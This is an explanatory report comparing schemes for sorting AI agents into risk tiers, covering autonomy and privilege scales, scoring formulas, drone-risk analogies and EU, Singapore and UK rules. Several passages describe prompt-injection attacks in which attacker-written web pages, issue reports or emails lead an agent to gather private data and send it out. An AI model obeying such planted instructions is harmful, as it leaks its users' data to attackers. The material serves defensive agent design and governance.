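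Efficacy is the only one of the four that comes close to describing reach, but its categories leave out the environments where many business agents operate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, environments where people carry out the agent's suggestions, and physical ones. B's database fits none of these because it is real, B changes it directly, and there is no physical object to move. They also give an efficacy of 0 to any agent that only observes, which overlooks the harm from disclosure. They suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could improve the efficacy rating. According to 凤凰网, the *Nature* version remains conceptual, with no working measurements and no agreement on who should assign the levels.

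### Combinations that are dangerous together

Some properties are harmful mainly in combination. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls three of them the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the user's private data and send it to the attacker.

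The attack works because a language model receives its owner's request and the contents of a web page as one run of text, and it cannot reliably identify which instructions have authority. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such a weakness, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft's Copilot. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data could leave. But a vendor cannot block that route for a user who combines tools from several suppliers.

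A single tool can give an agent all three properties. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, that could read public problem reports and private projects, and propose changes to code. An attacker could file a public report with instructions for the agent, which might then copy private material into a proposed change that the attacker could see. A form that listed only "connected to GitHub" would not show that the agent had these three properties.

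Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something such as a record or setting, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft. An agent that needs all three properties should run only with supervision, such as a person's approval.

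Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the user's inbox. The designer can block the attack by letting the assistant read messages only from trusted senders, by keeping it away from real private data, or by letting it send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Meta also allows some changes within a session. An agent might browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems, as long as it cannot switch back.

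The two rules give different results for the invented pair. B reads private records, including text that customers typed, so it has private data and untrusted input. It has no obvious way to send data out, so it doesn't have all of Willison's trifecta, but it fails Meta's rule because it can change and delete records. A passes both rules while it has only public pages to work with. If its user pastes a confidential contract into the question, A has private data, untrusted content and, through its web requests, a way to send data out.

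Rating each dimension separately misses the danger that comes from combining them. For example, a mail assistant might score "moderate" for reading outside content, accessing private data and sending messages, while an archive reader scores "high" for the first two but cannot send or change anything. Despite the archive reader's two high ratings, only the mail assistant can follow a stranger's instruction to send them a private file. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this, whereas lowering all three ratings a little may not.

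A list of tools is not enough either. Two companies could give their agents the same browser and private files. If one company starts a fresh session with no memory before its agent opens the files, hostile text from the web cannot carry over into that session. The two agents would still have identical profiles unless the form recorded which properties were present at the same time. OpenAI advises companies to review each capability alone and in combination. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), a draft taxonomy, uses six "independent axes". These help to describe an agent, but the risks may still depend on one another.

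The combination rules also miss some risks. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) objected to a Meta diagram that marked untrusted input plus the power to change state as "safe". An agent with no private data could still follow a stranger's instruction and do damage. Meta warns that the rule does not protect against ordinary agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may approve a harmful action without reviewing it.

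### What each scheme leaves out

The schemes cover privileges best and deployment locus worst. Only OpenAI's guide covers all five dimensions, but it gives companies no levels to assign. In the table, "left out" means the scheme does not use the dimension to distinguish agents, even if the dimension appears among the recommended controls.

| Scheme | Initiation mode | Deployment locus | Connectivity | Privileges | Blast radius |
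|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS: four scopes | Separates self-starting agents from the rest | Left out | Grows with the scope, not rated separately | Separates reading from changing | Left out |
| Huang: nine cells | Only in the examples | Left out | Left out | Read, write or both | Outside the grid, as a further factor |
| Safin and Balta: agency by autonomy | Left out, apart from the user's role | Only as a sandbox at level 2 | Separates local tools from outside sources | Five levels | Only whether changes are cheap to undo |
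| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: four properties | Only in the reasons for some autonomy ratings | Type of environment, not who controls it | Left out | Part of efficacy, not rated separately | Roughly, through efficacy |
| Willison: lethal trifecta | Left out | Left out | Untrusted content in, data out | Access to private data only | Left out |
| Meta: Rule of Two | Left out | Left out | Untrusted content in, messages out | Sensitive access and power to change state | Left out |
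| OpenAI: questions for a review | Records who or what began the task | Local, remote or hybrid | Data sources and destinations | Actions allowed for the task | Harm still possible after controls |

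## How are several dimensions turned into one tier?

A company that has rated B's privileges, connectivity and blast radius still has to decide which oversight duties apply to B. The company needs a rule for combining the ratings into one tier, and two reasonable rules can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

Two more invented agents are rated from 1 to 5 on autonomy, privileges and blast radius. A payroll agent can pay anyone from the company's account, but an accountant has to approve each payment, so it gets 1, 5 and 2. A marketing agent gets 3 on all three.

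| Rule | Payroll agent (1, 5, 2) | Marketing agent (3, 3, 3) | Can a low rating offset a high one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, with equal weights | 2.7 | 3.0 | Yes, at a fixed rate |
| Product | 10 | 27 | Yes, in proportion |
| Worst single rating | 5 | 3 | No |
| Gate: any agent that can pay money goes in the top tier | Top tier | Depends on the other rules | Not for the gated property |

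In a weighted sum, the designer's weights determine how much a lower rating on one dimension offsets a higher rating on another. With equal weights, one point less autonomy offsets one point more privileges, even if the extra point is the one that lets the agent empty the account. In a product, a single low rating shrinks the whole score. If the accountant stopped approving payments and the payroll agent's autonomy rose from 1 to 5, its product would rise from 10 to 50. Under the worst-rating rule, a low rating on one dimension can't offset a high rating on another. A gate is a separate condition that puts an agent in a high tier whatever its score, so a designer can add one to any of the other rules.

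Multiplying the ratings seems natural because risk is likelihood times severity. It also suits attacks that need several ingredients. An agent with no way to send data out, for example, can't complete Willison's lethal trifecta, however much private data it reads. But a product only reflects this if the missing ingredient is rated zero, and most scales start at 1. *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) multiplies criticality, autonomy, permission and impact. If each were rated from 1 to 4, an agent with three 4s and a 1 would score 64, less than the 81 of an agent with four 3s.

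### The worst of twelve ratings

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses the worst-rating rule. ARC is for agents that organisations build for their own use. Reviewers rate each agent 1, 2 or 3 on twelve dimensions. The table describes the lowest and highest ratings and shows how a strict reviewer might rate A and B.

| Dimension | Rated 1 | Rated 3 | A | B |
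|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is needed for every action | No real-time oversight | 2 | 3 |
| Decision scope | One task | The whole enterprise | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 1 | 2 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Carries out full transactions | 1 | 2 |
| System reach | One internal system | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 3 | 1 |
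| Blast radius | One user or a small group | The enterprise or the public | 1 | 3 |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 1 | 2 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated or most valuable data | 1 | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | Combines no data | Combines data across sessions or infers new facts | 1 | 2 |
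| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | External or multi-tool paths | 3 | 1 |

An agent is in Tier 1, the lowest, if every rating is 1 and the average is below 1.5. It is in Tier 2 if its highest rating is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. It is in Tier 3 if any rating is 3 or if it is at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale. Liu and colleagues include the average to separate low risk from medium, but it never changes the tier, because an agent can average 1.5 only if at least one rating is above 1, which already rules out Tier 1. The tier therefore equals the agent's highest rating unless its autonomy level raises it. Besides the level 5 rule, autonomy levels 3 and 4 can raise a "borderline" agent to Tier 2, though the rules don't define "borderline".

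On the strict reviewer's ratings, A and B both land in Tier 3. A does so because the reviewer counts public websites as third-party systems and A's page requests as a way data can get out. A drafts notes, but its company would then face controls such as outside validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting. A more lenient reviewer might count only systems that A logs in to, and treat its draft as its only output. Both of A's 3s would then become 1s, and A would drop to Tier 2. A's tier therefore depends on how the reviewer interprets two phrases, since the other ten ratings don't affect this outcome.

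Liu and colleagues rate seven typical agents to illustrate the method. Four are placed in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. A decision-support system averages only 1.42 but is placed in Tier 3 because it may read regulated data, which is the kind of case the rule is meant for. Two other results are odd. The paper elsewhere puts a code-completion tool that only makes suggestions in Tier 1, but the worked example puts it in Tier 2 because it remembers a session and sees confidential code. The transaction agent gets a 1 for action authority, although its job includes purchasing and payments. The rubric's description of a 3, "full transaction execution authority", seems to fit it better, and that score would put it in Tier 3.

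Adding dimensions to a worst-rating scheme puts more agents in the top tier. If an agent had a one in ten chance of a 3 on each of twelve unrelated dimensions, it would have a 72% chance of getting at least one 3. Real ratings tend to rise together, so the true chance would be lower, but adding a thirteenth dimension could only increase it.

Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that ARC is too restrictive. They mention that software for writing up medical consultations in Britain's National Health Service had high-risk features but turned out to be very useful. They answer that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards. This is persuasive for a property that can cause serious harm by itself, such as the power to make irreversible payments, but less so for long-term memory, which is also rated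 3 and does little harm in an agent that can only read public pages.

The rule is too lenient in another way, because it doesn't account for combinations. A mail assistant with all three parts of the lethal trifecta stays in Tier 2 if no single rating is above 2. ARC does account for combinations of agents, giving the whole system the highest tier of any member.

### A formula with weights

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for agents in financial firms that combines a product with a weighted sum:

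R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is impact, the most harm a wrong output could do, from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. T is the total for the agent's tools, up to a limit of 20. Each tool adds 0.5 if it reads internal data, 1 if it reads outside data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible changes. The highest possible score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38. Tier 1 starts at 75% of that, or 28.5, and Tier 2 at 40%, or 15.2. Tier 1 is the riskiest, the reverse of ARC's numbering.

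Suppose agent A has an impact of 2 and two tools, one to search the web and one to fetch pages. Agent B has an impact of 9 and four tools that make irreversible changes, which bring T to 20.

| Agent and supervision | I | A | T | R | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, staff see only the exceptions | 9 | 4 | 20 | 29.6 | 1 |
| B, someone reviews the log every day | 9 | 3 | 20 | 24.2 | 2 |
| B, someone approves every action | 9 | 1 | 20 | 13.4 | 3 |
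| A, staff see only the exceptions | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5.6 | 3 |

The formula separates A from B much better than ARC does. But B leaves the top tier, Tier 1, if somebody reads its log each morning. The reader would notice a bad run sooner, but only after B had finished deleting. If a person must approve every action, B joins A in the lowest tier, Tier 3. Tier 1 agents must pass prompt-injection tests and tests of extreme inputs to their tools, while Tier 3 agents need only a check on the distribution of their outputs. So nobody would have to test whether text in a customer's address field can hijack B, on the assumption that the person approving its actions would notice.

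Narayanan and Nagaraj limit T so that an agent doesn't look dangerous merely for having many tools. Their example is a document indexer with 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. Adding its tool points to I × A would give 32, close to the scores of the most dangerous agents, whereas their formula gives 9.2. They note that tools can add at most 8 points, less than the 15.2 needed for Tier 2, so "tool breadth alone can never lift an agent above Tier 3".

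This is sensible for the indexer, but the abstract's broader claim that tool breadth alone can never lift an agent's tier is false for any agent already near a cut-off. With no tools, B at autonomy 4 would score 21.6 and be in Tier 2. Thirty-five tools that only read internal data would raise its score to 28.6 and move it to Tier 1. An agent whose impact times autonomy is 20 would score 12 without tools, and 40 such read-only tools would lift it from Tier 3 to Tier 2.

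The limit also applies to dangerous tools. Four ways to make a wire transfer and 40 ways to read a database both give T = 20, and a fifth way to make a transfer adds nothing. The impact rating does cover the danger of a transfer, but the score then depends almost entirely on that rating being cautious. I × A has a weight of 0.6 and T has a weight of 0.4, but I × A can reach 50 and T only 20, so impact and autonomy supply up to 30 of the 38 possible points. Autonomy is also counted twice, because the paper's example of an impact of 10 is an agent that can write to a trading system without human confirmation.

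### Ratings are not quantities

Multiplying impact by autonomy makes sense only if an impact of 10 is twice an impact of 5. The impact scale only ranks agents, from those that look things up, through those that advise a decision-maker, to those that trade directly. An agent with I = 9 and A = 2 scores 18, and one with I = 4 and A = 5 scores 20, so the second looks slightly riskier. But if each extra point of impact doubled the possible loss, the first agent's loss would be 32 times the second's, and multiplying by autonomy would make the first about 13 times as risky. The riskier agent changes even though the order of the ratings is the same in both calculations.

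Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined this kind of problem in risk matrices, the tables that many organisations use to turn ratings for frequency and severity into a priority. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. If the frequent hazards are mild and the rare ones severe, it can do worse than chance.

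Agents A and B, with the failure rates and costs assumed earlier, fit that last pattern because A fails often at low cost and B fails rarely at high cost. On two five-point scales, A might get 5 for frequency and 1 for severity, and B the reverse. Multiplying the ranks gives both agents a score of 5, although B's expected loss is 125 times A's. The formula in *Recursive Governance* has different inputs, so Cox's 10% figure does not apply to it, but the problem with multiplying ranks does.

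*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and recommends fully quantitative methods instead. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, includes a statistical caveat about ordered scales in its scoring system for agents. Cox advises using risk matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind each rating. This may be more practical for now, because a company that has never seen B fail could only guess the failure rate that a quantitative method needs.

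Raters also disagree. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites research in which people understood verbal descriptions of risk very differently even when given guidelines. It also reports Hubbard's finding that 75% of answers on five-point scales are a 3 or a 4. Changing B's autonomy score from 3 to 4 moves it from Tier 2 to Tier 1. Impact may be no easier to rate than autonomy, since Cihon and colleagues' raters, who read agents' code, agreed least about what actions the agents could take.

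Narayanan and Nagaraj publish scores for 17 invented agents, so readers can check how much one point matters. Ten of the agents are in the top two tiers. If a reviewer scored each of these ten one point lower on impact, four would drop a tier. A capital reporter would fall from Tier 1, and three agents would fall from Tier 2: one that values collateral, one that classifies documents and one that sends alerts about breached limits.

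Neither scheme has the data needed to show whether its cut-offs are in the right places. Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the 0.6 and 0.4 themselves, and say that a real firm would need to calibrate the limit on T against its own operations. Their simulation shows, for example, that when the trade-execution agent fails a test, the system blocks the six agents that depend on it and leaves the other ten running. It does not test whether Tier 1 agents cause more harm than Tier 3 agents. Liu and colleagues describe their seven profiles as illustrative, acknowledge that users may interpret the rubric differently, and report no trial with several raters. Both sets of tiers are therefore still organised expert opinion. They are a reasonable basis for deciding which agents to inspect first, but a weak basis for deciding which can go uninspected.

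### How drone regulators combine ratings

Aviation authorities had a similar problem with drones, whose risk depends on their size and speed, the people below and the aircraft nearby. The *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), by JARUS, an international group of these authorities, sets out a method for reducing these factors to one of six levels. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adopted a version of this method and describes it in its *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025).

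The operator first looks up a ground risk class in a table that sets drone size and speed against population density. A three-metre drone over a suburb with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre is in class 6. Most steps in density are tenfold and add one point. A safety measure must usually cut the number of people at risk by about 90% to take a point off. The points therefore work roughly like logarithms, with each point subtracted dividing the risk by ten. The points that *Recursive Governance* assigns for impact have no such fixed size.

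Suppose the drone has a parachute that earns the maximum credit of two points, which lowers its ground risk class to 4. The operator then finds the flight's air risk class, which ranges from a (crewed aircraft hardly ever fly there) to d (encounters are most likely). A second table combines the two classes. In effect, each class sets a minimum level, and the flight gets the higher of the two. For ground risk, the minimum is level I in class 2 or lower and rises by one with each class, reaching VI in class 7. For air risk, it is level I in class a, II in b, IV in c and VI in d.

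In air class b, the parachute lowers the flight from level V to level III. In class d, the flight stays at VI, because the parachute protects people on the ground but not the passengers of a helicopter. The worst-rating rule applies here too, but to two levels instead of twelve ratings. A flight with a ground class above 7 falls outside the method, and the operator may need to certify the drone instead.

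SORA thus lets a safety measure offset only the risk it reduces. By the same principle, human approval would offset B's risk of wrong deletions, but not the risk of disclosing records that B has already read. The formula in *Recursive Governance* does not make this distinction, because lower autonomy reduces the entire I × A term.

An operator also needs evidence to claim the credit. At level V, EASA requires a type certificate, an official approval of the drone's design. Up to level III, most of the evidence about the design is a declaration. But an operator who claims the maximum credit for a parachute needs EASA to verify its design, so EASA still checks the part that justified the lower level. Narayanan and Nagaraj ask a senior risk officer to countersign the impact rating, but don't ask for the same check on autonomy.

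JARUS deals separately with the risk that a drone leaves its planned area. A small drone at level I or II needs the strongest containment if more than 400,000 people are gathered outdoors within a kilometre. At level IV or above, the weakest containment is enough, because the operator has already provided more assurance that the drone will stay under control. An agent that gets a low tier because it runs in a sandbox is like the small drone at a low level, since the low tier is justified only to the extent that the sandbox contains the agent.

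Drone regulators have advantages that people classifying AI agents lack. SORA deals with deaths, which are easy to count, and its target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. It leaves out privacy and financial loss, which make up most of the harm B could cause. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, says the method is only for uncrewed aircraft and would need significant changes even for other new kinds of aviation.

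The method's numerical basis has not made it easy to use. EASA notes that census maps typically show business districts as unpopulated. According to EASA's *eSORA User Guide* (2025), many applications contain errors or omissions, largely because operators misunderstand the process. The final level is a label for how much evidence the operator must provide, not a quantity.

For agents, the severity part of such a scale looks easier to build than the likelihood part. If B's owner has 50,000 customer records and limits each run to fifty merges, the number of records at risk in one run falls a thousandfold. That would lower the score by three points on a scale like SORA's. An outsider could check the limit by trying a fifty-first merge on a test copy.

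## How do laws and official guidance sort agents now?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, entered into force in August 2024. It sorts systems mostly by the job that the provider, the company supplying the system, intends them to do, whereas European drone rules sort flights by physical risk. The Act has no class for agents. Two agents with the same intended job are normally in the same class, even if one can only read files and the other can delete them.

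The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's summary, *AI Act* (2025). An agent is usually a system built on such a model, so both sets of rules can apply.

The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems have to meet detailed requirements, some others only have to disclose that they are AI, and the rest have no special duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, so that level matters most to a company deploying an agent.

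### Intended purpose decides the class

Article 6 gives two routes to high-risk status. The first is for AI in regulated products, such as the safety component of a surgical robot, where EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second is for uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics;
- critical infrastructure;
- education and training;
- employment;
- essential private and public services;
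- law enforcement;
- migration, asylum and border control;
- justice and democratic processes.

A system in one of these areas qualifies only if it has one of the specific uses listed under that area, such as selecting job applicants or judging a person's creditworthiness.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) makes intended purpose the "only relevant determinant" for the second route. Human involvement doesn't affect whether a use is on the list, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Human oversight is instead one of the duties that follow from being high-risk. This reverses the formula in *Recursive Governance*, where having someone approve every action moved agent B from the top tier to the lowest.

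Neither of the two invented agents is high-risk under Annex III, because the list doesn't include drafting notes, which A does, or merging customer records, which B does. This holds even though B can empty a live database. If the company built a version of A to read job applications and rank the candidates, that version would be high-risk even if it had no passwords and could change only its own draft.

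This result is understandable because the law here is meant to protect job applicants, and a ranking can keep an applicant from getting an interview without any access to the company's systems. But it means that an agent's class under Annex III is a poor guide to what the agent could damage.

An agent's classification can depend more on which organisation it works for than on what it can access. The European Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering. The firm is acting on its own behalf, so its system is not high-risk as a law enforcement tool. If the police had asked a private firm to run a similar system for them, that system could be high-risk.

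The Act mentions autonomy but doesn't rank systems by it. Its definition of an AI system covers machines with "varying levels of autonomy" and sets no threshold. Before the Commission adds a use to Annex III, Article 7 requires it to consider how autonomously a system acts and how easily people can reverse the outcome. Providers don't grade their own agents by these properties.

### The exemption for minor tasks

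A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3), if its provider can show that it does at least one of the following:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
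- it prepares for an assessment that comes later.

All four grounds for the exemption assume that the system does not materially influence a decision. The provider makes this assessment itself and doesn't also have to show that the system is harmless. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work.

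The boundaries are narrow. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system that handles visa files can convert scans into text, sort documents into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. It can't hide documents or label them "useful" or "less useful", because that would shape the officer's judgement. A system that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions may be doing preparatory work, but recommending what to do in a particular case goes beyond that.

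Human involvement can help show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but a provider can't obtain the exemption just by adding a human approval step.

Suppose a public agency used B to find duplicate benefit claims. If B only marked exact duplicates, it might qualify for the exemption, even if its login also allowed it to delete claims. If B merged or deleted claims itself, the exemption would be hard to defend, since someone could lose their benefits if their claim went missing. Under the test, the deletion would count as an influence on a decision about a person. The unused permission probably wouldn't count, although a security reviewer would worry about it first.

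The draft directly addresses agents with several components that work together, and the provider has to classify these components as one system if their combined output materially influences an individual decision in a listed use. For example, one agent might extract facts from job applications, another compare them with the vacancy and a third write the shortlist. The first agent's task may look procedural by itself, but the three together select applicants.

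The draft is less clear about whether a harmless component of an agentic system can be exempt. One paragraph applies the rule to linked actions that together serve a high-risk purpose, and another allows the exemption for functions that are "genuinely separable". A third could be read as denying it to any component of a complex interconnected system, "such as agentic AI systems". The narrower reading, which keeps the exemption for separable functions, seems more likely because the aim is to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a system up. A company with a document sorter inside a larger agent would still want the final text to be clearer.

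### An agent with no fixed purpose

Intended purpose is easy to apply to software that scores exams, but much harder to apply to a general assistant that can summarise a report and rank job applicants with the same tools and permissions.

The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Gardhouse and colleagues say this leaves it unclear whether a provider could avoid the high-risk class by describing an agent's purpose differently, or whether authorities could look at how people actually use it. If the provider's description alone decided the class, agents with large effects could fall outside the main duties.

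Under the European Commission's draft, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. This applies especially where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts more of the responsibility on the user. In its view, users of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot define its intended purpose by deciding how to use it, so they may take on the provider's duties if that use is high-risk. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which refers to the provider's intention. The two positions are compatible in one case, where the provider has clearly excluded recruitment and an employer uses the assistant for it anyway. The employer has then changed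 the purpose and may legally become the provider.

The strict approach closes an obvious gap, but it makes the provider of a general assistant choose between excluding eight areas of ordinary working life and accepting high-risk duties for the whole product, even for the many customers who only want help with email. The provider faces this choice whether or not the assistant can send the email itself.

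### Separate duties for models

The rules for general-purpose models come closer to the properties that agent schemes measure. Providers of models that can do a wide range of tasks have duties, which increase if the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its most advanced capabilities could cause significant harm across the EU market or society. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a model's level of autonomy or tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates it as a systemic-risk model.

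Gardhouse and colleagues describe a voluntary code of practice that specifies providers' duties for these models. Under the code, providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must test the model both on single questions and with the tools and surrounding software that could turn it into an agent. If the risk is unacceptable, they must restrict the model or withhold it.

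These duties matter for agents, but they can't distinguish one deployed agent from another. A and B run on the same model, so they have the same model class. The provider can test how well the model uses a database tool, but it won't know that B's owner has given B permission to delete every customer record. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that model providers can't fully anticipate the risks from a particular set of tools and surroundings, while the companies that know those surroundings often lack the provider's technical knowledge.

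### The guidelines are a draft and the duties are not yet in force

The European Commission published the guidelines in draft on 19 May 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a law firm's update, gives 23 July as the end of the consultation. The guidelines still appear to be a draft as of early December. Even a final version would not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Companies are using the draft anyway. In July, Secure Privacy (2026), which sells compliance software, called it the reference text for classification decisions.

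A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's duties for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They did not publish the first standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, until October 2026.

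Other parts of the Act already apply. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026. Since then, an agent that talks to customers has had to tell them it is an AI.

Policy specific to agents is at an early stage. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*, that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considered agents to be covered mainly by the rules for general-purpose systems, while the AI Office was still assessing the new risks they pose. The European Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

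### Singapore lists factors instead of classes

Singapore's framework starts from the agent's properties. IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary guidance and sets no fixed tiers. Dayos, the automation firm, devised its three tiers itself.

IMDA separates an agent's autonomy from its action-space, the range of actions its tools and their permissions allow. An agent that controls a whole computer through the screen has an especially large action-space, because it can do almost anything a person could do with the same mouse and keyboard.

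IMDA's full list has ten risk factors, five for severity and five for likelihood. The table's first two columns come from the framework, and the others apply it to the invented agents.

| Factor | What raises the risk | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | | | |
| Domain and use | Little tolerance for error, or many critical processes depend on the agent | Low: a draft note | High: live customer records |
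| Sensitive data | Access to personal or confidential data | Low, unless the user pastes some in | High |
| Access to external systems | The agent can leak data to them or disrupt them | Some: it sends requests to websites | Low |
| Scope of actions | It can write as well as read, or has many tools | Low | High |
| Reversibility | Changes are hard to undo or create obligations | Low: the user edits the draft | Moderate or high, depending on backups |
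| **Likelihood** | | | |
| Autonomy | The agent chooses its own steps | High: it chooses its own searches | Low if it follows a fixed procedure |
| Task complexity | Many steps, or difficult analysis | Moderate | Low or moderate |
| Exposure to external systems | Outsiders control what the agent reads | High | Low, apart from text typed by customers |
| Outside provider or operator | The company has little visibility or control | Depends on the supplier | Depends on the supplier |
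| System complexity | Several agents interact or form feedback loops | Low | Low |

Agent A looks worse on likelihood and Agent B on severity, as in the earlier cost estimate. But IMDA gives no weights or rule for combining the factors, so one company could give both agents the same oversight and another could treat B much more strictly without either misapplying the framework.

This version added the last two factors on the list. System complexity matters because several agents together can behave in ways nobody would predict from testing each one alone. In IMDA's example of a conflict, a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent blocks large refunds to protect revenue.

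IMDA has also applied the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through chat apps such as Telegram. It advises keeping the standard version away from systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions, and using several agents with narrow roles instead of one "all-powerful" agent. The advice is not binding, but a company can follow it without deciding what OpenClaw is for, the question that makes general assistants hard to classify under the EU Act.

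### Where autonomy is already a legal test

British law on self-driving cars shows how classifying a system by autonomy can change who is legally responsible for it. Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025), in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, explain that under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driver's seat is not criminally responsible for how the car drives while it is driving itself. Responsibility moves to the authorised company, usually the manufacturer or software developer. A 2018 law lets an injured person claim quickly from the car's insurer, which can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

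Soder and colleagues propose five similar levels for AI agents, so that responsibility for harm moves towards developers as users lose control. In their summary, responsibility starts to move at level 3, but in their detailed discussion it stays mainly with users through level 3 and moves at levels 4 and 5. The levels also depend partly on how general an agent is and what tools and environments it can access, so they measure more than autonomy.

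The comparison with cars is more useful for deciding who should pay than for deciding how closely to supervise an agent. It also fits business agents less well, because B's owner chose its credentials and decided to run it at two in the morning, while a passenger doesn't choose how a car's brakes work. If the law moved all responsibility to the developer because nobody was watching B, the owner would have less reason to limit what B can delete.

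Other laws and guidance written before agents became common mostly sort AI by what it is used for. South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, defines "high-impact" AI through fields such as energy, health care, hiring and lending. Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, covered systems that were a substantial factor in "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs or housing. NIST, the American standards body, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework has no fixed classes, but it discusses how human roles vary between manual and fully autonomous systems.

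| Law or guidance | Autonomy | Access and privileges |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for systems | A factor when adding listed uses, not a test for each system | Absent as a test |
| EU AI Act, rules for models | A factor in finding systemic risk | Tool use is a factor |
| Singapore's framework | A factor to consider | Several factors to consider |
| UK laws on automated vehicles | A legal criterion, for vehicles only | Absent |
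| South Korea's AI Basic Act (2024 text) | Absent from the definition of "high-impact" | Absent |
| Colorado's AI law (2024 text) | Absent, though the system's part in a decision matters | Absent |
| NIST's framework (2023) | A factor to consider | Not singled out |

### Should the law classify uses or agents?

The best argument for classifying by use is that the same action can be trivial in one setting and serious in another. Ranking restaurants and ranking asylum applications may need the same model, tools and permissions. A scheme based only on the agent's properties would put both in the same class, and would not account for the harm that advice can do when people follow it.

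Courts are also familiar with these categories because they already decide disputes about hiring, credit and public benefits, and the EU Act takes its definition of profiling from data protection law. A judge could draw on years of employment cases to decide whether a system was selecting applicants, but would have much less guidance on whether an agent was at level 3 or level 4, especially since the published scales define those levels differently. A closed list is also predictable, and the European Commission defends it as a way to avoid unnecessary burdens on most systems in the eight areas.

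The case for adding agent properties begins with agents that have many uses, or that have harmful powers in a use Annex III does not list. Gardhouse and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*. It lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The losses were trivial, but shopkeeping is not an Annex III use, and giving the agent a much larger budget would not make it one. The list would miss B for the same reason.

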